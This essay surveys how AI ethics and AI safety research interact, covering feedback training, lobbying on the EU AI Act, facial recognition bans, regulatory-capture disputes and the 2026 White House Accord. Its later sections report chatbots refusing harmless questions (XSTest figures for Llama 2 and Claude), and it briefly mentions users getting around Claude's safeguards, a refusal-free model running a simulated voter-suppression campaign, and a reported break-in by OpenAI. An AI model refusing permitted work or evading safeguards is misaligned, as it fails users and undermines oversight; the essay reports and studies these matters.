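The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A leads by one point. The chatbot is then adjusted over many rounds to produce answers with higher scores.

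In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to make GPT-3 follow instructions. When told to be respectful, the new model produced about 25% fewer toxic replies than GPT-3, but it did no better on two tests of social bias. The same year, researchers at Anthropic collected separate judgements of which answers were more helpful and which were more harmful, and trained a chatbot on both. The borrowing is clear because these papers cite the 2017 work and some of the same people were involved.

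Ethics research then supplied some of the tests. In 2023 Ganguli and colleagues used BBQ, a test for social bias, on chatbots trained with feedback. They found that asking a large enough model to avoid stereotypes made it less biased, and that more feedback training usually strengthened this effect.

Ethics researchers raise a serious objection to feedback training, that a single score hides disagreement among raters. Suppose 70% of raters find a joke about a minority harmless, while the 30% who object mostly belong to that minority. The reward model scores the joke as the better answer, and the chatbot learns to tell it. A company can choose its raters more carefully or also train on written principles, but somebody still has to decide whose judgement counts. Bo and colleagues add that feedback training treats people as a "training signal", without any study of how the product affects them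 when they use it.

### Company groups that do both

Some company researchers study what happens to users. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind argued in 2023 that a safety evaluation should have three layers. To test for false medical advice, for example, evaluators would ask whether a model can produce it, whether people who read it believe it, and what happens to public health if millions of people use the model. Weidinger's team found that most existing tests stopped at the first layer.

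In 2025 Weidinger published *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* with a group that included Raji, Margaret Mitchell and Anthropic's Ganguli. They argued that AI evaluation should learn from fields such as aviation and medicine, track how systems perform in real use, and have the support of lasting institutions. The paper is one of the clearest examples of ethics and safety researchers working together. That September, DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the severe risks in its Frontier Safety Framework, which now sets a threshold for harm to users' beliefs as well as for cyberattacks and weapons. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who works at both DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, co-wrote the 2026 mapping of the two fields.

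Anthropic's Societal Impacts team studies how people use Claude. Its paper *Values in the Wild* (2025) used privacy-preserving software to analyse a sample of 700,000 conversations and identified 3,307 values in Claude's replies. Most were values Anthropic had hoped for, such as professionalism and transparency. A few replies expressed values such as dominance and amorality, probably because users had found ways around the model's safeguards. The study of everyday values therefore also produced a possible way to detect such attacks.

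In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment from Anthropic in which they asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the programmers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. How AI affects workers is an ethics question, but this result also matters for safety, because people who don't understand code can't check what an AI has written.

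Such work is still unusual. Bo and colleagues write that until very recently, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI paid more attention to what their models can do than to how people use them. One of their interviewees, a policy manager at a nonprofit, distrusted evidence from companies that have a business reason to make their models look robust. But only the companies have their users' conversations, so outsiders can't easily repeat a study like *Values in the Wild*.

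### Where cooperation stops

The two fields meet most often over value alignment, the question of which values an AI system should follow and how to instil them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that about 25% of the papers that bridge the fields deal with learning rewards from people, compared with 10% of the papers that ignore the other field. A bridging paper on this topic typically raises an ethical question about a safety method like reward modelling, such as whose preferences it should reflect. The subject also provokes the sharpest disputes. Learning rewards from people features in 37.5% of the papers that attack the other field, and some of these deny that conflicting values can be combined into one target.

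The two fields hardly cooperate on more technical work, and none of the 59 bridging papers deals with robustness against attack. Papers that cite discrimination as a danger seldom offer a method for reducing it. About 47% of the bridging papers discuss discrimination and related harms, but fewer than about a quarter propose techniques for fairer design. That share is smaller than among papers that ignore the other field, but the numbers are too small for this difference to be reliable.

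The gap in robustness research matters in practice because a safeguard developed in one field can cause a problem that the other is trying to prevent. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language have made models more biased against marginalised groups. They also cite a mathematical proof that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. They recommend studying how such safeguards interact and who is hurt when they conflict.

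Safety researchers also need evidence about people, which many of them are poorly placed to collect. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals could run a covert campaign to discourage voting. The model scored 29.5 out of 32, but Anthropic recorded the result as inconclusive because it had used simulated social media users and could not tell whether the campaign would have changed real voters' beliefs. Social scientists know how to study persuasion in real people, although an experiment on voter suppression would need very careful ethical limits.

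The experts surveyed by Bo and colleagues explain why such studies are rare. They rated each barrier from 0 (no effect on their work) to 4 (a large effect). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. After losing a grant, one interviewee had to abandon a study of how people work with AI, at an estimated cost of $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. New models also come out so often that a study with human participants may be about an old one by the time it ends.

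Unfamiliar methods are another barrier. Technical researchers rated uncertainty about how to do human research at 1.9, while researchers who already study people and technology together rated it at 0.87. One technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence such as interviews is easier to manipulate than numbers. Some of the pressure comes from colleagues. A woman in a theoretical research group avoided human studies because she feared that others would dismiss them as "woman" research. A doctoral student whose supervisor cared only about benchmarks was slipping social questions into a thesis that looked like ordinary AI research.

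To lower these barriers, Bo and colleagues suggest joint supervision for students and research grants that allow for the higher cost of studying people. They also warn against "human-washing", or adding a few participants to a study to make it look better grounded than it is. Companies and nonprofits often have no formal ethics board to approve human research. The policy manager who distrusted company evidence got around this by funding student fellowships at universities, which have such boards.

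## Does ethics work inside companies help or hinder laws in the public interest?

It has done both. Ethics staff at technology companies have produced methods and evidence that legislators later used, but their employers have also cited ethics work when arguing for milder laws or none. The record suggests that this work helps most when outsiders can check it and force the company to act on it. This matters for AI safety because laws on documentation, testing and whistleblowing can cover severe risks as well as bias.

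### How ethics work could hold back a law

Critics say that when a company publishes voluntary principles, a law seems less urgent. The company also pays for academic research, they say, and academics come to treat the harms as technical faults that it can repair. By the time legislators write a law, in this account, many of the available experts work for the industry or depend on its money. This is usually called ethics washing, which means using visible ethics work to improve a company's image or avoid regulation without changing its conduct.

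Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that policymakers agreed they had to do something about technology but not on what to do, and that ethics was easier than law. He described a conference panel at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for that.

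Wagner also criticised the European Commission, which was planning voluntary AI guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why it didn't enforce those rights instead. If a company ignores a voluntary guideline, the people harmed can't use the guideline to take the company to court.

Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, made the best-known case that ethics work inside companies hinders laws in the public interest in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). Ochigame described three options for a technology: no legal regulation, moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments without hurting profits much, and restrictive regulation that limits or bans its use. Companies tend to support the first two. In 2019 four American cities, including San Francisco, passed bans on facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied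 in Washington state for a law that would require tests for bias instead. Ethics teams are good at designing such tests, so their work can make moderate regulation seem sufficient.

Company money can affect what academics study even if nobody is dishonest. Cynthia Dwork, the lead author of a 2012 paper that arguably founded the study of fair algorithms, worked at Microsoft at the time. She told Ochigame that she had long cared about discriminatory advertising, and that managers encouraged the research because Microsoft was building an advertising system and wanted it "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame thought her intentions were honest. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compared the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Among computer science professors at four leading universities whose funding could be traced,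 it found that more than half had taken money from large technology companies. This figure does not measure how much the money changes what they write.

Ochigame's most detailed example is the Partnership on AI, a group that Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. In 2018 its staff drafted a statement about a California law that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that score the risk of releasing a defendant. Ochigame and other Media Lab researchers wanted the Partnership to oppose the scores altogether, because they are based on arrest records that reflect biased policing. The draft instead listed minimum requirements for using the scores responsibly. Joichi Ito, the lab's director, complained privately that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say".

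This is weaker evidence of self-interest than it looks because, as Ochigame acknowledges, none of the major companies in the Partnership sold these tools. The final statement also said that many experts thought nobody should be detained because of a score alone. California's voters rejected the law in a 2020 referendum.

### Who lobbied on the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which came into force in 2024, is the most thorough AI law so far, and companies worked hard to influence it. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* cites research by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, which found that two thirds of the meetings members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations. Meta sent policymakers a 134-page document with suggestions for rewriting the Act. OpenAI lobbied to weaken the Act while publicly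 calling for regulation.

Most of this was ordinary lobbying that did not depend on an ethics team. But Google reportedly also suggested copying a phrase from its own ethics guidelines into EU recommendations, which is much closer to what Wagner feared. A company that writes its principles early can offer them to officials as ready-made text.

Companies can also use ethics concerns to resist safety laws. Nick Clegg, then in charge of Meta's public policy, urged people to focus on "current problems" such as detecting AI-generated content rather than on "speculative future risks". Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, so concern for present harms probably wasn't the only reason for this advice.

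Still, the voluntary guidelines that Wagner criticised did not prevent a law. The Commission's expert group published them in April 2019. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained that its industry members had insisted on removing "red lines", such as a ban on governments scoring their citizens. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years later, and the final version bans social scoring. Nobody can know whether the law would have come sooner without the guidelines.

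### How ethics work could help a law

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that companies use ethics to argue for deregulation, but warns that people tired of ethics washing may dismiss ethics and moral philosophy altogether. Legislators would then lose some useful help.

Ethics researchers can develop methods that laws rely on. A law can't sensibly require a company to test for bias, for example, if nobody knows how. Ethics teams can also be a source of experts for governments. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Twitter's ethics team until Elon Musk's layoffs, later became a US science envoy for AI. Deborah Raji, who had worked with Google's Ethical AI team, took part in the US Senate's first AI forum in 2023. Critics of ethics washing worry about people with this kind of career, but someone who has left a company can criticise it more freely than a current employee can.

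A company's own research can also become evidence against it. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked internal studies, including some that linked Instagram to harm among teenage girls. She testified to the US Senate and the European Parliament. Legislators could cite the studies only because Facebook had paid researchers to do them. But a company that fears such leaks may stop commissioning research that could embarrass it.

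### Documentation duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act is a good test of whether ethics work supplies methods, because anyone can compare its text with earlier research. In 2018 Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, and several colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* that every dataset come with a record of where the data came from, how it was collected and labelled, and what it was suitable for. Model cards, which date from the same year, do a similar job for finished models.

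The Act requires something similar for "high-risk" systems. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Before selling it, the company must write technical documentation that covers:

- the origin and main characteristics of the training data, and how people selected and labelled it;
- how accurate the system is, including for the particular groups of people it is meant to be used on;
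- any foreseeable risk of discrimination or harm to health, safety and fundamental rights;
- how a person can oversee the system.

The section on training data even uses the word "datasheets". The drafters may have taken the idea from Gebru and her colleagues, but engineers have long used datasheets for electronic parts, and the EU already required technical files for products such as machinery and medical devices. Most likely, the idea of a compulsory file came from product safety law and ethics researchers influenced its contents, especially the results for different groups.

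The legal version is stronger than a model card, which is voluntary, because under the Act a regulator can demand the full documentation and punish a company that doesn't have it. It is weaker in that the company doesn't have to publish the documentation, so a rejected applicant or an academic may never see the figures.

The Act also extends documentation to the models that worry safety researchers. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document how they trained and tested them. Developers of the most capable models must also test them against attacks, assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute and others had campaigned to bring general-purpose models into the Act. Ethics researchers developed this kind of documentation to reveal bias, and it is now part of a law that also covers loss of control.

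The Act goes further than requiring documentation, which Ochigame might call the moderate kind of regulation that companies can live with. It also bans social scoring, the indiscriminate collection of face images from the internet to build recognition databases, and most software that infers employees' emotions. Companies have had more success in delaying the Act. After complaints from industry, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems by more than a year.

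### Why companies stopped selling facial recognition to police

In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling facial recognition to American police, or promised not to start. Outside audits, pressure from employees and a national protest movement all contributed to these decisions, which people often credit to AI ethics. The order of events helps to separate the influence of each.

In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested whether three companies' software could tell men from women in photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries. The software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft and IBM, two of the companies, soon improved their products.

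In a 2019 follow-up study, Raji and Buolamwini found that Amazon's software misclassified the gender of about 31% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Amazon objected that guessing someone's gender is different from matching a face to a police photograph. The objection was technically right, but at the end of that year the US standards agency, NIST, reported that many of the 189 face-matching algorithms it tested produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

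Amazon meanwhile kept selling the software to police despite objections from its own employees and others. In June 2018, soon after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed the sales, employees asked Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, to stop them. Some shareholders proposed a ban in 2019, but the rest voted it down. AI researchers, including some at Google and Microsoft, also signed a public letter against the sales.

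A police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis on 25 May 2020, and millions of people protested against racism in policing. IBM announced on 8 June that it was leaving the general facial recognition business. On 10 June, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its facial recognition software. On 11 June, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a national law regulating it.

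The timing suggests that the protests were the immediate cause. But technology companies could have responded to racism in policing in many ways, and these three probably chose to act on facial recognition because of the audits.

An effect of internal ethics teams is harder to find. Microsoft had an ethics committee and had already refused to sell the technology to a California police force, partly because it risked misidentifying women and minorities, so ethics work may have made the decision easier there. But Amazon, which had no publicly known comparable committee, acted a day earlier. Internal and external work are also hard to separate. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when *Gender Shades* came out, and Microsoft was one of the companies it audited. But the project began as Buolamwini's research at MIT, and Microsoft did not control it.

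The pauses did not lead to the national law that Amazon and Microsoft said they wanted. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, but the pauses were voluntary, and other companies, such as Clearview AI, continued to sell facial recognition to police.

Washington state's facial recognition law, passed in March 2020, shows that company ethics work can both help and hinder laws in the public interest. Its sponsor, Joe Nguyen, was a state senator who also worked for Microsoft. The ACLU's state branch had wanted a moratorium, but the law allowed public agencies to use the technology under certain conditions, much as Ochigame had predicted. But one condition requires vendors to let independent testers check whether the software works worse for some groups. Buolamwini and Gebru had needed nobody's permission for their audit, but a company could have changed its terms to prevent the next one.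 The law removed that option for software that the state's agencies use.

### Are warnings from AI companies a form of regulatory capture?

Critics now accuse safety work of aiding regulatory capture, much as they accuse ethics work of ethics washing, which means avoiding a law. Regulatory capture means bending the law towards the interests of the companies it is meant to govern. An AI company might do this by warning that AI is very dangerous, then supporting rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

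David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture several times. In October 2025 he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September 2026, Sacks told him to go ahead and slow down without a law. In a post quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he argued that AI companies already had a selfish reason to be careful, because they could face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

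On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a more detailed plan for legislation. He wants companies to assess the risks of models that they train or use internally, and he wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test those models. Evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to develop the next one. The government could also block a model if its safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities.

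Sacks again called this regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He is right about costs in general, since a $5 million audit is a minor expense for a company with $5 billion in revenue but could bankrupt one with $10 million.

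Whether it applies here depends on who would have to follow the rules. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a framework covering only developers that used more than 10^25 calculations to train a model. Those developers would also need either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A law with those limits would exempt a start-up customising a small model but would still affect a new company that grew large enough to compete with Anthropic.

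The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article written before the November plan, raises a different concern about evaluators' ties to Anthropic. It says that METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The article also says that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These ties are a good reason for a law to let somebody other than the company choose and pay its auditors, though they don't show that an evaluator's findings are wrong, and METR has published strong criticism of Anthropic.

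Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for years, had replied to such accusations in October, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He argues that people with nothing to gain are just as worried, citing a survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Others gave up money to warn the public, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked $2 million in OpenAI shares. Alexander also points out that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, and he thinks a plot to profit from such warnings would be very foolish.

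Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their employees from talking about extinction. The companies would have little reason to do this if fear were their marketing strategy.

These replies make it very unlikely that the warnings are a deliberate trick. The survey shows that the fear is common outside companies, though it doesn't compare how worried academics and company staff are. The replies are a weaker defence of any particular law. Amodei could be sincere and still prefer rules that suit Anthropic, because people tend to find their own company's practices reasonable.

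A better test is whether the proposed law could hurt the company that supports it. Amodei's plan would let the government block Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes passages in which Amodei also says that following the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

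Many critics think the plan is too weak, nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz supports the plan's risk assessments but doubts that anyone could stop a company from gaming them. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as the real one. If the rules are that easy to satisfy, the problem will be closer to ethics washing than to a barrier against start-ups.

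Ochigame's 2019 article connects the two accusations by suggesting that some large companies might prefer mild regulation to none, since they can more easily pay for the teams that compliance requires. Although Ochigame wanted stricter laws and Sacks wants fewer, both suspect that large companies will support a rule if their rivals find it harder to follow.

Anthropic has taken some of Sacks's advice to slow down on its own. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also plans to test a 14-day wait before a new model helps develop later ones, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, so it will probably always do less voluntarily than it would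 accept as a rule for everyone.

### Will the promises of December 2026 replace a law?

On 29 September 2026 Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. They agreed to four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. On 3 December the White House announced dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

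| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safeguards | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those safeguards | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene the board committee to check that it is keeping its promises | End of January 2027 |

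These promises could prepare the way for a law. Auditors would gain experience, the companies would have to write down their standards, and legislators could later make the best parts compulsory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the Accord itself says turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

Companies' voluntary promises could replace a law. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei welcomed the Accord but argued that the public would be in danger if even one company abandoned its promises.

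In his 2018 essay, Wagner proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethics programme seriously, and they work well for a safety programme too. Under these conditions, a programme must have independent external oversight, stable standards, and openness about how the company reaches its decisions. It must also involve the people it affects, leave their legal rights intact, and explain what happens if it conflicts with the law.

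The Accord is strongest on oversight, because each company must hire an outside auditor and report to independent board members. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Two companies could hire auditors who looked for different things, and both could claim to have passed. The companies will develop the standards in regular meetings with one another, and the four layers give no formal role to the people affected by the companies' models. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

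It is also unclear how much power the internal teams will have. They are supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems they find, but ethics teams have often had similar duties without the authority to delay a launch. Google signed the Accord in the same month that it moved its responsibility team into the division that handles lobbying. The risks listed in the Accord include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An auditor could check for all of these without checking whether a model discriminates against anyone.

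An earlier arrangement suggests what companies will accept. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets companies give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. A draft had allowed 90 days, and technology companies had pushed for 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the final version "gets the balance right". Companies therefore bargained hard even though the scheme was voluntary. If they support a bill that makes the Accord's promises compulsory, with penalties, they probably meant the promises as a step towards regulation, but if they cite the Accord as a reason to reject such a bill, it will have become the kind of substitute for regulation that Wagner described.

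### Have ethics and safety groups backed the same laws?

The AI ethics and AI safety communities have sometimes cooperated, most clearly when companies or the federal government tried to stop all state laws on AI at once. They have cooperated less in writing new laws. A 2024 Transformer article argued that both communities had supported the EU AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order, but bickered while the industry lobbied against regulation.

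California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, is mainly a safety law. It requires developers of the most capable models to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly before it passed. OpenAI said afterwards that it could "live with it".

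The bill's three sponsors came from different backgrounds. The Secure AI Project works on severe risks, and Economic Security California Action campaigns against economic inequality. Sneha Revanur founded the third, Encode (formerly Encode Justice), in 2020 to oppose the California bail law that Ochigame wrote about. Encode began by fighting biased algorithms, and five years later it was helping to pass a law about catastrophes.

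But SB 53 does much less for people who work on ethics. It doesn't address biased hiring software, and its whistleblower rules would not protect a member of an ethics team who reported such software to a regulator. It does include plans for a public computing cluster that universities could use, which might make academics less dependent on company money.

The two communities had a stronger reason to cooperate over federal pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. More than 100 organisations, including civil rights groups, trade unions and academic centres, signed a letter against the provision. Safety groups such as Encode and the Future of Life Institute also opposed it, as did the AI Now Institute, which Kate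 Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded to study AI's social effects. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* reported that Amodei called the proposal "too blunt". The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

In December 2025, Trump tried another route, signing an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*, the order's targets include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs", a phrase aimed at rules against algorithmic discrimination such as Colorado's. They also include laws that may force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution, which could cover safety laws like SB 53. The order therefore gave both the ethics and safety communities laws to defend.

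This alliance could break down if Congress offers one side a deal, such as strict federal rules for the most capable models in exchange for overriding state laws on everything else. Amodei says that states should be free to go further than federal safety rules. Mowshowitz agrees about the most capable models, but is open to overriding state laws on "content labeling, deepfakes or child safety". Many ethics campaigners would see that as giving up their own laws to get the rules that the other side wants.

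They may also disagree about how much power to give the government. After Trump's order of June 2026, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that voluntary testing was not enough and that the government must be able to block dangerous models. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also thought testing made sense, but he told Engadget that an administration could use security as a pretext to block a model for political reasons (*Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*). A law could satisfy both men if it gave the government power to block a release but required it to publish its reasons and let the company appeal to a court.

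Some of the distance comes from strategy. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that safety advocates have traditionally worried that campaigning on issues like jobs and surveillance would push extinction risk out of legislation, and that they preferred quiet meetings with officials to public campaigns. The article argues this left room for industry lobbyists. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and investors, says it has raised $140 million.

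The November 2026 elections made a federal law more likely, because Democrats won both houses of Congress and voters of both parties want stricter rules. However, overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each house, so Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects a strong standalone bill to be hard to pass. He sees a better chance for measures with support in both parties, possibly including compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Those two would suit a joint campaign if the law covers employees who report discrimination as well as those who report a catastrophic risk.

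## Does poor ethics work turn AI practitioners against safety?

Poor ethics work probably does little to turn AI practitioners against safety. Companies have introduced some clumsy restrictions in the name of ethics, and practitioners mocked them, but support for safety research among AI researchers held up over the same years. The damage is easier to find among politicians and investors who treat ethics and safety as one thing, and among programmers who remove the safeguards from downloadable models.

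The worry depends on four claims:

1. Some ethics work is weak.
2. Practitioners notice.
3. They blame safety researchers for it too.
4. They then resist safety work.

All four have to be true of the same people. For example, an engineer who laughs at a chatbot's silly refusal but blames the company's lawyers for it does no harm to AI safety.

### Where the worry comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, forecast that "ethical" discussion of AI would do more harm than good. He expected it to be "a cheap, easy, attention-grabbing distraction" from the technical questions that would decide the outcome. Readers disagreed about what he meant by "ethical". One thought he was dismissing work on present-day problems, and replied that such work might make academics more willing to discuss severe risks. Another thought he meant the ethics of future systems as capable as people.

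The second reading fits Yudkowsky's other views better. He thought the first people to build such a system should give it the smallest task that would help. His favourite example was asking it for two strawberries identical down to their cells. An AI doesn't need a theory of morality for that, so he saw little use in debating which morality to give it. On this reading, he was criticising philosophical debate as a distraction, not warning that corporate ethics teams would damage safety's reputation with engineers.

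In a 2022 post on two forums that safety researchers use, one writer worried that the filters on public image generators and chatbots could hurt safety's reputation, and called them "safety theater". A filter hides bad output without changing the model, so people may think the model is safer than it is. If a company calls its filter "AI safety", people who resent the filter may dismiss the whole field. The evidence for this was a handful of tweets, and one critic claimed to be able to find two opposing tweets for each of them.

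Paul Christiano, who had led early work on training with human feedback, put the argument more carefully that December, two weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (Christiano, 2022), he estimated the risk of an irreversible catastrophe at 10–20%. Alignment techniques can make a chatbot honest or "extremely conservative and inoffensive". He feared that if companies presented inoffensive chatbots as alignment's great success, people who found them frustrating would turn against alignment itself. He wanted people to judge a company's rules about sex or politics separately from the problem of AI that might kill everyone, and he did not accuse any company of making a mistake.

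One commenter replied that a backlash might be partly reasonable, because a technique that makes AI obey its developer could concentrate power in very few hands. Christiano answered that anyone with that fear should oppose AI development instead of hoping that nobody can control AI. Whoever is right, people who resist alignment research for this reason aren't confusing it with ethics work.

Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, accepted Christiano's claim but thought he had missed the larger danger, which was the backlash safety researchers caused by neglecting problems such as biased software and self-driving cars. He thought people who worked on those problems should have been allies, and several had told him they felt dismissed. He also thought safety researchers would learn useful methods from near-term work. Making recommender systems go well, for instance, requires working out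 what people want rather than what they click on.

One critic replied to Casper with the opposite advice. He wrote that the people who build AI see most near-term "AI safety" staff as "annoying scolds", and that researchers worried about extinction should therefore keep their distance from those staff. Casper wanted to win over ethics researchers, while his critic wanted to win over engineers. Neither had much evidence. Casper called his view "overwhelmingly clear" based on a few months of conversations, and his critic cited none.

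### Three kinds of weak ethics work

Ethics work can be wrong. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, whose quality Google disputed, repeated an academic estimate of the carbon emissions from one way of designing language models. Google researchers later calculated that the estimate was about 88 times too high.

Ethics work can also be too vague to use. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) cites at least five earlier studies that make this complaint. Suppose a bank's principles require an engineer to make its lending model fair. In one group, 60 of every 100 applicants would repay a loan, and in another, 30 would. A model that predicts repayment perfectly would approve only those applicants, so the second group would get half as many loans per 100 applicants. If the engineer instead makes the model approve 45 of every 100 in each group, it has to reject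 15 people in the first group who would repay and lend to 15 in the second who wouldn't. Each result is fair by a common definition, so the engineer can't tell from the principles which one to choose.

The worry that poor ethics work harms safety's reputation mostly concerns a third kind of weakness, crude restrictions on a product. Millions of users can encounter a silly refusal and post screenshots of it, while a vague principle annoys only the few engineers who have to apply it.

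### Chatbots that refuse harmless questions

In 2023 Paul Röttger, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published XSTest, a test with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a computer program). It also has 200 questions that a model should refuse, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and partly refused about another fifth. Röttger and colleagues thought the model was reacting to single words instead of the meaning of the sentence.

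Training on human feedback can unintentionally teach a chatbot to refuse borderline questions. If raters pick the less harmful answer to such a question, they will nearly always choose a refusal, so the chatbot learns to refuse anything similar. Anthropic's researchers noticed in 2022 that their chatbot had become evasive in this way, and they designed their next training method partly to stop it.

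Refusals of harmless requests then fell quickly. Anthropic reported that Claude 2.1 wrongly refused 35.1% of the harmless XSTest questions and that Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, refused 9%. By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 refused fewer than 0.1% of the harmless requests on a different test, run by Anthropic. The two tests aren't comparable, and XSTest is too easy to distinguish between recent models. In August 2025, OpenAI changed its approach and trained GPT-5 to give whatever part of an answer is safe, whereas its earlier models either answered fully or refused.

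Some of the remaining refusals come from safety work. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. The first version blocked too many harmless questions to be practical, but a later version increased refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points. A biologist whose legitimate question gets blocked today may have more reason to complain about safety researchers than ethics staff.

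### Gemini's historical images

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people in February 2024. Within weeks, users were posting its images of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms and of American founding fathers who weren't white. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable". Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than 4% of its market value the following Monday.

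Google had been trying to fix a real fault in image generators, which learn from pictures on the internet and so tend to produce a white man when asked for "a doctor". Retraining a model on better data is slow and expensive, and pushing it towards variety after training is much quicker. OpenAI had done this with DALL-E 2 in 2022, apparently by adding words such as "female" or "Black" to some requests without telling the user.

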